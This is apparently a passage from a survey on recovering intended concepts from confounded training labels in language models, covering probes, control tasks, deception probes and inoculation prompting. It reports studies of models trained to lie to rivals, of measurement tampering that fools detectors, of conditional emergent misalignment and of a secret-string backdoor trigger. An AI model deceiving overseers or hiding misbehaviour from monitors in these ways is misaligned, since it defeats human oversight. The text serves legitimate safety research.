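A probe trained on clean labels might learn the concept from those labels rather than find it in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this objection about probes for grammatical properties in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They argued that a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn as well as on what the representation contains, whereas a common view treated those results as a simple measurement of the representation.

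Their remedy is a *control task*, which only the probe itself could learn. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the recipe for part-of-speech tagging. First assign every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "walk" might become an adjective. Then relabel the whole dataset with these tags and train the same kind of probe on it. The probe's *selectivity* is

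selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95 percent on the real task and 90 percent on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy could reflect the probe's ability to memorize. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural network probes with similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

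Kirichenko and colleagues ran a check with a similar purpose. They made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. The bottom half determined the label, and the top half served as the proxy. For comparison, they trained a network on the top halves only, which did not require it to learn anything about the bottom halves. They then fitted a new final layer to classify the bottom halves.

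| Bottom half | Accuracy with features learned from the top half only |
|---|---|
| Digits 7 and 9 | 92.5% |
| Coats and dresses | 92.1% |
| Cars and trucks | 61.4% |

A final layer trained on clean labels can therefore do well even with features that were never trained for the task. When the proxy matched the label in every training image, networks trained on the full images did no better than this comparison on clothing or vehicles, so their readouts for those objects are not evidence that the intended concept survived or ever formed. On digits they did better, with 99 percent against about 92. When 1 or 5 percent of the training images were conflict cases, they beat the comparison on all three.

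A failed readout is also inconclusive. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) points out that when one way of removing a proxy from a trained network fails, a different readout might still recover the target information.

Critics accept the need for a baseline but dispute the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives each word a single tag, although a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best way to solve the control task is to memorize each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unknown words, which is not much like a task in natural language.

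*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. The paper's prompting-based probe reached 74.5 percent accuracy on random tags, 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. One possible explanation is that a representation that identifies each word already contains most of the information needed to match words to tags, even random ones.

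Neither the objection nor the replies deal with confounded labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property. But a probe trained on the developer's Spanish code and English prose could follow language and still be highly selective, because the model encodes language too. High selectivity can show that the probe has found a property the model encodes without showing that it is the property she wanted.

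A control can address a proxy if the researcher already suspects it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's chain of reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeds the control's by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, and position cannot explain this difference.

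### Models that give wrong answers to Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested recovery more directly by training probes on labels that fit two rules. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models that answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and make systematic mistakes when the name is Bob.

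On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a result if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one. For 31 + 24, Alice accepts 55 and Bob accepts 65. On movie and product reviews, Bob's label depends only on whether the text contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive ones.

The probes are trained on Alice's examples, where "this answer is correct" and "the model will give this answer" fit every label equally well, as Mallen and colleagues note. On Bob's examples, where the two conflict, a probe that tracks the truth should stay accurate, while one that predicts the model's output should make Bob's mistakes.

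Like Shrivastava and colleagues, they measure recovery as the share of the gap between a floor and a ceiling, but in AUROC instead of accuracy. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on true labels in Alice's contexts. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts and scored against true labels. In the hardest test, the probes are trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones. The floor is then 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would recover half the gap.

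The table gives the average share recovered by each method.

| Probe | Alice → Bob | Alice's easy questions → Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 66% | 54% |

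On average, every method followed the truth more than the model's output, although the labels were consistent with either. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A final-layer probe trained on true labels for Bob's contexts reached about 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 in Alice's. The intended concept therefore survived almost completely in these models, though recovery was good rather than complete.

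Bob's rule persisted in the same way. Probes trained on Bob's labels in his contexts did not simply switch to matching the model's output in Alice's contexts. Mallen and colleagues take both results as evidence that the models represent knowledge regardless of which name is in the prompt.

### Labeled and unlabeled probes

The labeled probes did better than CCS and PCA even when they used the same contrast pairs. CCS and PCA don't need labels, so they can also train on Bob's questions and on hard ones. But when Mallen and colleagues trained them on all the questions, the share of the gap they recovered on Bob's hard questions fell from 54 to 15 percent for CCS and from 54 to 36 percent for PCA, even though the researchers used Alice's labels to decide which end of each scale meant "true".

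A likely reason is that Bob's prompts add his answer as another feature that differs within a contrast pair, much like the professor's opinion in Canavan and colleagues' experiments. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods gain nothing directly from not using labels.

Still, CCS and PCA probes that did well on Alice's easy questions nearly always did well on Bob's hard ones too. This is useful because some labeled probes did very well on Alice's questions but followed the model's output on Bob's, and a developer who checked only held-out accuracy on Alice's questions could not have told these probes from the ones that generalized.

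### Choosing a layer without conflict cases

Most of the misleading labeled probes came from late layers. Early layers contained little information of any kind, middle layers tended to follow the truth, and later layers sometimes followed what the model was about to output.

Mallen and colleagues turned this pattern into a rule for choosing a layer. Measure each layer's AUROC on held-out examples from the training distribution and take the earliest layer that satisfies

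AUROC − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5)

If the best layer scores 0.90, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.88, and the rule picks the first layer that reaches it. All results in the table use this rule.

The developer could apply the rule with only confounded labels, since it needs no conflict cases. But the rule comes partly from how probes transferred in these same models, and it depends on the model forming the intended concept before settling on an output. It would not help with Spanish code, because early layers easily detect the language of the text.

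### Why quirky models may be too easy

The largest reservation about the quirky models is that Mallen and colleagues trained them on correct labels as well as mistaken ones. Every model received correct labels whenever Alice's name appeared, for hard questions as well as easy ones, so training rewarded it for continuing to compute the truth. The developer's classifier is not rewarded in training for keeping code separate from Spanish.

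Mallen and colleagues acknowledge the more troubling possibility that a model always uses a mechanism that does not track the truth, and that this mechanism gives wrong answers only on questions nobody can check. The human simulator from the story of the diamond and the vault is such a mechanism. In that case, no name in the prompt would mark where the truthful computation stops, and there might be no truthful computation to find.

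The fine-tuning method also matters. Most of the quirky models were trained with rank-8 LoRA, which changes a model relatively little. On the models where the researchers compared the two methods, full fine-tuning lowered the share recovered by the best probe from 76 to 69 percent, and the share recovered by the difference of means from 68 to 57 percent. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory, that a strong model trained too long on a weaker model's labels overfits their mistakes.

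Training on a single narrow task may also leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, which would make purpose-built models easier to probe than models that learned a proxy during long and varied training. Experiments with the Mistral-7B models give this worry some support. Replacing one fixed prompt format with a mixture of at least ten cut the share recovered by CCS from 67 percent to about zero, but the share recovered by logistic regression rose from 63 to 70 percent.

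Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's contexts without reading the truth. They recorded the probe outputs from every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged new questions on which these outputs formed an unusual pattern. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of 0.95. In a follow-up, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many kinds of features and scoring rules, but no detector worked across all models and tasks. They think the approach may suit low-stakes uses but needs considerable progress before anyone relies on it for high-stakes ones.

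### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces a harder test in which nobody trains the true answer into the model. One of its four datasets turns the diamond story into short Python programs. A program might remove the diamond from the vault and rewrite the vault's printed description so that it still contains the word "Diamond".

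Each example comes with several measurements, such as whether the description mentions a diamond. In the *trusted* examples, the measurements always match the truth, so "the diamond is there" and "all measurements are positive" fit the labels equally well. In the *untrusted* examples, some measurements are wrong. An example whose measurements are all positive is a *real positive* if the diamond is there and a *fake positive* if it isn't.

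Roger and colleagues score a detector by its AUROC in distinguishing real positives from fake ones. A detector that responds only to the measurements can't do better than 0.5, because every measurement is positive in both cases.

They compared two kinds of detector. Two simple baselines fine-tune the whole model, either on the trusted examples alone or on all the measurements. A third fine-tuned detector, *exclusion fine-tuning*, leaves out some of the untrusted examples when training the model to predict whether all measurements are positive. They hoped the model would then connect this prediction to the real outcome and ignore signs of tampering.

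The probe-based detectors start from a model already fine-tuned to predict the measurements, tampered ones included:

- A *trusted-set probe* learns from the trusted examples, where truth and measurements agree.
- A *tampering probe* learns to recognize examples whose measurements contradict each other, on the theory that something like tampering caused the contradiction.
- A *dirtiness probe* learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the theory that fake positives will look stranger than real ones.
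- *Probing after concept erasure* first removes the direction that separates positive from negative measurements, then trains a probe on the trusted examples.

The erasure step replaces each activation z by

z − (z·d)d

where d is a vector of length 1 that points from the average untrusted negative to the average untrusted positive. This removes what a linear probe could use to predict the measurements, in the hope that a direction for the truth remains.

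| Dataset | Result |
|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Four techniques clearly beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The tampering probe did best, followed by the dirtiness probe and concept erasure; exclusion fine-tuning did poorly |
| Properties of edited texts | The tampering and dirtiness probes beat the simple baselines |
| Correctness of Python functions | The simple baselines beat both the probes and exclusion fine-tuning |

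Probe-based detectors therefore had an advantage on some datasets, though none worked on all of them. On the stories, a detector with access to the true labels was nearly perfect, and no other technique came close. The trusted-set probe scored well below 0.5 there, so it ranked fake positives above real ones. The model's activations did distinguish the two, but the most natural rule to learn from the trusted examples ranked them in the wrong order.

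Reading the activations alone was not enough. The tampering probe also uses contradictions among the measurements, which reveal some of the tampering without true labels. The developer with Spanish code has only one label per passage, so she would have no contradictions to use. If she had several imperfect detectors with different weaknesses, she could look for passages on which they disagree.

The study leaves some doubt about how close the probes came to the detector with true labels. On the diamond dataset, the main text says that no technique came close, while the summary table lists four that did. Roger and colleagues also used true labels to choose which techniques to present, which may make the set look better than it would in practice. They consider the function dataset the most realistic of the four, except that it shows the model the test cases. The techniques failed on it, but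 the models there could barely predict the measurements or the truth in the first place.

### When a truth probe scores below chance

Recent studies report conflicting results on how well deception probes generalize. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Jayabahu, trained probes on honest and deceptive instructions and got AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on new kinds of strategic deception. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) found an average AUROC of only 0.376 outside the training domain after reinforcement learning, even though the reinforcement learning was not designed to defeat the probe.

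A model can still represent the truth in a readable form when a truth probe's AUROC falls below 0.5. Jayabahu tested this in the game with allies and rivals, using a version of Gemma-2-9B that had been rewarded for lying to rivals and did so every time. Across three training runs, a truth probe fitted to conversations with allies averaged an AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer when the speaker was a rival. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the true bit.

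The explanation is the confound between the true bit and the answer the task calls for. With rivals the two are opposites, so for any probe

AUROC for the called-for answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

A score of 0.006 for the truth is therefore a score of 0.994 for the called-for answer, which means the probe had followed the second rule almost perfectly. Mallen and colleagues found the same pattern in late layers. Depth mattered here too, since in every case of this kind whose layers Jayabahu plotted, the ally-trained probe still ranked the truth perfectly at some earlier layer.

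Jayabahu does not claim that this explains the failures in other studies. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may also be reading a retained copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation was at chance through layer 16 of Gemma and reached 1.000 in later layers, so it was probably not reading a copy from the prompt there. But that model was following an instruction to lie and lied only part of the time. Three attempts to train a model to lie selectively about an inferred bit failed, so it remains open whether the truth would survive in that case.

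Comparisons between prompts can also mislead when a new probe is fitted for each prompt. Jayabahu gave a Llama model 14 versions of the instruction to lie and fitted a new ally-trained probe for each. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which suggested that some instructions had inverted the model's representation of the truth. But a single probe, trained once and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14, so much of the apparent change came from refitting the probe. Fixed probes have limits too, since probes trained with a stated bit fell to as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit.

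*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) studied deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion weights. Such probes score above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but are fragile when the distribution changes. Adding varied writing styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on unseen styles to about 0.98 in both the 4- and 27-billion-weight models. This is good evidence that the failures came from narrow training data rather than a loss of information. But varying the style only breaks confounds that involve style, so any other feature shared by all the deceptive examples would still be confounded with deception.

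Even a probe that detects the truth may not reveal what drives the model's answers. Jayabahu added the successful probe's direction to the activations of the Gemma model that always lied to rivals. At the layers and strengths tested, this made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a model that lied because of an instruction, the ally-trained probe was the worse detector, but its direction had a larger effect on the answers. A developer could use the better probe as a monitor, but she should not expect to correct the model by adding that probe's direction to the activations.

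## Can prompts or changes to fine-tuning point a model to the intended rule?

A prompt can point a model to the intended rule if the trainer can state that rule and the model is not strongly biased toward a proxy. Changes to fine-tuning can keep a model from adopting a proxy, but the best-tested ones require the trainer to know what the proxy is.

### Naming the rule in a prompt

A task description such as "Is this passage code?" names the criterion, which no number of confounded labels can do.

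*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested how much such information helps with in-context learning, where a model learns a task from the examples in a few-shot prompt. Each prompt contained 16 examples, and two features fit all the labels equally well. In one case, the examples labeled 1 were positive movie reviews and those labeled 0 were negative restaurant reviews. The researchers tested the model on 1,200 conflict cases, such as positive restaurant reviews, and counted how often it followed each feature.

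The experiments used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model and one trained further to follow instructions. In each dataset, one feature was the property marked by the dataset's own labels, such as sentiment. The competing features included length, punctuation and topic. The table shows how often the models followed the dataset's own label on conflict cases when given only examples in the prompt.

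| Dataset's own label | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | 89% | 97% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 46% | 46% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 32% | 66% |
| Yes-or-no answer to a question about a passage | 38% | 73% |

Both models strongly preferred sentiment and had no clear preference on toxicity. On the other two tasks, the base model tended to use proxies such as word overlap, while the instruction-tuned model mostly used meaning. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed that model to similar tasks.

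### How far a prompt can shift the choice

Si and colleagues then tried four ways of steering the models:

- An *instruction* at the start of the prompt describes the intended feature.
- *Informative label words*, such as "short" and "long", replace the labels 1 and 0.
- An *explanation* after each example gives the intended feature as the reason for its label.
- *Conflict cases*, with labels that follow the intended feature, replace half of the examples.

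In the hardest test, the models had to follow one of the competing features instead of the dataset's own label. The first row of the table shows how often they did so without help, and the other rows show the change from that rate in percentage points.

| Change to the prompt | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Instruction | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Informative label words | +15.6 | +24.4 |
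| Explanations | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Conflict cases | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions helped the instruction-tuned model but not the base model. Even so, the instruction-tuned model followed the intended feature in only about 55 percent of conflict cases with an instruction and 64 percent with explanations.

Results varied widely around these averages. When the competing feature was sentiment, telling the model to go by the source of the review (movies or restaurants) raised the share of answers that did so from 8 to 99 percent. Telling it to go by the final punctuation mark raised the share that did so from 1 to only about 15 percent. Replacing half of the examples with conflict cases helped even less for punctuation, raising the share from 1 to 2 percent.

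One possible reason is that the models had trouble detecting some features. Si and colleagues suspect this for word overlap, which the instruction-tuned model used slightly less when told to use it. A test without a competing feature would show whether the model could not detect the feature or detected it but relied on another.

Informative label words sometimes worked better than conflict cases. Si and colleagues take this as a sign that in-context learning is partly a matter of recognizing a familiar task rather than learning a new one from the labels. The success of few-shot prompts with random labels also supports this interpretation. A developer with a few labeled conflict cases may therefore benefit more from fine-tuning on them than from putting them in a prompt, at least if her model resembles the models tested.

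The experiments date from January 2023, and current models follow instructions much better, so the figures probably understate what a prompt can do today. But models newer than GPT-3 can have the same problem. The base Llama model that Canavan and colleagues tested in 2026 usually answered according to political leaning when the prompt asked about factual correctness.

### Requesting the unwanted behavior during training

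*Inoculation prompting* changes the prompts used in fine-tuning so that they ask for the unwanted behavior. Two groups developed it independently in 2025 and published papers with the same main title. The trainer follows four steps:

1. Collect the training prompts and responses, including responses that show the unwanted behavior.
2. Add a sentence to each prompt that requests or describes that behavior.
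3. Fine-tune the model on the altered prompts and the original responses.
4. Use the model with ordinary prompts, without the added sentence.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the method on math solutions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning on these, GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals, even for unrelated requests. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals. When they included a sentence about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitalization.

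Spanish and capitals always occur together in these data, as Spanish and code do in the developer's collection. However, a response can be both Spanish and capitalized, so the model can learn both traits, whereas a classifier has to choose one answer when two rules conflict.

### An experiment with restaurant reviews

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method by training Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They selected the training data to make ambiance a proxy for sentiment. Every review that mentioned ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had a score of 0, 1 or 2. Tags listed each review's topics, which made the proxy easy to learn. In the test data, the correlation was reversed.

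The inoculation prompts described the proxy, for example by stating that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than others. Over at least ten training runs, the best of six such prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the proxy. Even the worst did much better than ordinary training followed by a corrective instruction at test time that scores could range from 0 to 4 regardless of category. That instruction made little difference by itself, so reminding a model of the intended rule may not help much once it has learned a proxy.

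Prompts that attributed higher sentiment to reviews about food or shoe size worked much worse than the correct description. Inoculation also helped in a second version, where food was the proxy and no tags marked it.

In another experiment, on sycophancy, the training data showed a user proposing a solution to a math problem and the assistant praising and confirming it. The user was always right, so the rules "confirm correct solutions" and "agree with the user" both fit every example. Most prompts that told the model to assume the user was correct reduced its agreement with wrong solutions, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the math task.

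Small changes in wording could make a prompt much less effective. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Training with prompts that asked for praise made the model praise users less, but it still agreed with their mistakes. The trainer therefore has to describe the right proxy, and describing something that merely accompanies it may not be enough.

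### Why inoculation might work

Tan and colleagues suggest that the added sentence makes the unwanted behavior less surprising. If the prompt already leads the model to answer in Spanish, the model can fit the training data with less change to its general tendency to do so.

They tested this explanation by first training a model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then fine-tuned it on capitalized Spanish text. Adding "You are Bob" to the training prompts worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly, although the sentence doesn't mention Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than asking for capitals, so a learned association was not always enough.

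Wichers and colleagues express a similar idea as a formula. Let T* be the strength of a trait in the training responses, and let Tₛ be its strength in the untrained model's responses to the inoculation prompt. Training with that prompt should change the trait under an ordinary prompt by

k·(T* − Tₛ)

where k is the share of the effect that carries over from one prompt to the other.

As an invented example, suppose that agreement with the user has a strength of 90 in the training data and 10 in the untrained model, and that k is 1. Ordinary training raises it by 80 points. If an inoculation prompt raises it to 85 before training, training adds only 5 points, so the final strength under an ordinary prompt is 15. A wanted trait still increases by the full amount if the inoculation prompt does not affect it.

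That condition does not always hold. In one test, the training responses were playful and brief, and asking for brevity in the prompt kept GPT-4.1 mini from learning to be brief, but it still learned to be playful. In another, the responses were empathetic and playful, and asking for playfulness kept the model from learning either trait. Playful responses also tend to be empathetic, so the prompt had already produced much of the empathy that training was supposed to teach.

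Following the formula means choosing the prompt that most strongly brings out the unwanted behavior before training. Across four settings, the correlation between how strongly a prompt did this and how well it worked ranged from 0.57 to 0.90, and was highest in the ambiance experiment. But the formula does not explain why some prompts worked well as inoculation prompts for the base model Qwen 2, since none of them made it cheat on programming tests before training.

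### What inoculation would do with confounded labels

Inoculation would probably help less with the developer's original data than it did with the restaurant reviews. Suppose she adds the sentence "Spanish passages belong to category X" to her training prompts. If the model follows that sentence perfectly, it makes no mistakes on her data, so training pushes it toward neither the language rule nor the code rule.

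The restaurant reviews gave the model more to learn, because ambiance showed only whether a score was in the upper or lower range, and the model had to use the rest of the review to tell a 3 from a 4. The developer would have to supply the missing information herself, for example by asking about code when she uses the model.

In the feature-strength study, naming the *intended* feature during training usually shifted the fine-tuned model in the right direction. But by the same reasoning, the model may have learned to follow the intended rule only when asked, so it may follow the rule less if the developer later removes that instruction.

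### When the unwanted behavior returns

An inoculated model can still show the unwanted behavior under certain prompts. In the ambiance experiment, the inoculated model relied on the proxy more than the ordinary model did when the test prompt included an instruction to do so.

More troubling examples come from studies of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues sharply reduced this effect on three datasets by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts. But models trained this way could still become misaligned when given the prompt "You write secure code", which describes the opposite of what they had learned.

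Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same problem on three datasets. Their inoculated models behaved well on standard tests but not when the prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if that prompt was harmless or meant the opposite. Training on data that included reasoning or came from the model itself reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

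Mixing in good examples had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary chat. The trained model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but 25 percent of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. It had apparently learned to behave badly only when the context looked like code, so tests without such contexts could not reveal the problem.

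*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behavior when their activations are closer to those of the inoculation prompt. Activation similarity predicted this better than comparisons of the text alone, so a developer could use activations to look for prompts likely to bring the behavior back.

### Later versions of inoculation

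Plain inoculation can also suppress the trait the trainer wants. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes *stratified inoculation*, which adds the inoculation prompt only to examples with both the wanted and the unwanted trait. Clean examples get other prompts, including neutral ones and negations of the inoculation prompt.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares this with a version that uses a specially trained new word. The table gives the paper's results for a Qwen model on one task. Leakage measures how much of the unwanted trait remains, from 0 to 1.

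| Training method | Leakage | Wanted trait retained |
|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 0.887 | 89.7% |
| Plain inoculation | 0.285 | 19.3% |
| Stratified inoculation | 0.137 | 96.2% |
| Inoculation with a new word | 0.119 | 98.5% |

Plain inoculation removed most of the wanted trait in Qwen and in a Gemma model. In a third model, OLMo, it cut the wanted trait by about half without reducing leakage. The new word also failed on one task, which involved greatest common divisors.

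Stratified inoculation needs clean examples, but the developer's collection contains no code without Spanish. If she had English code with correct labels, she could also add it directly to her training data as conflict cases.

All these methods require the trainer to know something about the unwanted behavior, though a general description is sometimes enough. Tan and colleagues trained a model to misbehave whenever a secret string appeared in the prompt. An inoculation prompt that mentioned only "an unusual token" greatly weakened the string's effect, while prompts that did not mention a trigger were much less effective.

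Inoculation prompting also requires the model to produce the behavior on request. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), inoculation prompts often failed to produce harmful behavior in the untrained model, possibly because the model refused. The method would work poorly for a proxy that the trainer can describe but the model cannot act out.

### Removing the proxy's direction during training

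*Concept ablation fine-tuning* (Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) uses internal representations to correct fine-tuning instead of replacing it. The trainer finds a direction for the unwanted concept, removes it from the model's activations during fine-tuning, and stops removing it afterward. Tan and colleagues group it with other methods that intervene on activations during training.

The removal applies the same projection that Roger and colleagues used to erase the measurements, z − (z·d)d, where d is now the direction for the unwanted concept (language, in the code example). With language removed, fine-tuning would have to rely on what remains, including the presence of code. The model could not have learned to use the removed direction during fine-tuning, so the proxy should have less influence once the activations return to normal.

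The hard part is finding d. The two classes in the developer's data differ on average by a + b, where, as before, a is the activation difference for code and b is the one for Spanish. A direction taken from her labels would therefore mix the two, and removing it would eliminate the entire difference between the class averages, including the part due to code.

She would have to find b separately, for example by comparing English and Spanish versions of the same prose. This comparison needs no labels for code, but she has to know that language is the proxy.

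Projecting out even the correct direction can cause problems. If a and b meet at an angle θ, the projection shortens a to |a| sin θ, which leaves 87 percent of its length at 60 degrees but only half at 30 degrees. The model may also represent language in other directions, which fine-tuning could still use to learn the proxy.

According to Wichers and colleagues, a related method from Chen and colleagues (2025) instead steers the model's activations toward the unwanted behavior during training so that the model does not internalize it. The reasoning is the same as for inoculation prompting, but the trainer needs an activation direction for the behavior instead of a description of it.

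### Changing the training objective

Another option is to keep the data and change what training rewards. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce good responses, with direct preference optimization (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which also learn from bad ones.

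The researchers applied each method to three Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They built nine datasets with artificial patterns, such as good answers that always contain a date, and made the pattern affect either 10 or 90 percent of the examples. The table shows average accuracy at the two levels for seven of the datasets. On the other two datasets, which tested instructions about sentence endings, accuracy was close to zero for most models.

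| Task and pattern in the good answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math: certain common words | 55 → 57% | 78 → 78% | 80 → 81% |
| Math: results only from 1 to 5 | 54 → 64% | 79 → 78% | 80 → 75% |
| Questions about a text: certain words | 47 → 47% | 31 → 31% | 31 → 31% |
| Questions about a text: a date | 40 → 42% | 31 → 30% | 30 → 32% |
| Questions about a text: answer late in the text | 44 → 32% | 31 → 30% | 30 → 29% |
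| Questions about a text: always "no answer" | 47 → 11% | 31 → 28% | 31 → 20% |
| Writing with a tiny vocabulary | 39 → 33% | 40 → 37% | 38 → 40% |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are often more robust in math, while SFT does better on questions about a text. But these gaps are mostly just as large when only 10 percent of the examples contain the pattern, so they may have little to do with the proxy. In the first row, for example, SFT trails KTO by about 25 points at both levels.

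The change from 10 to 90 percent is more informative. Averaged over the seven rows, accuracy fell by about 5 points with SFT, 2 with KTO and 1 with DPO. Most of SFT's drop came from the dataset in which the good response was always "no answer".

This difference may exist because DPO changed the models less, leaving them closer to their original behavior, and not because DPO is better at finding the intended rule. The researchers trained with SFT for three passes through the data and with DPO for only one, at less than a sixth of SFT's learning rate. The feature-strength study also gives little reason to expect an advantage from DPO, since its DPO models followed the same feature as ordinary fine-tuned ones when one feature was much stronger.

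The tests also did not directly measure which rule the models had learned. A model could learn to insert a date and still answer correctly, so accuracy alone would not reveal this.

A trainer can switch to DPO without knowing either rule, but DPO requires rejected responses. In the datasets with added words or dates, the chosen responses contained the pattern and the rejected ones did not, so the comparisons rewarded the proxy too. A trainer who knew the proxy could include it in both responses, so that the model would have to learn from some other difference between them.
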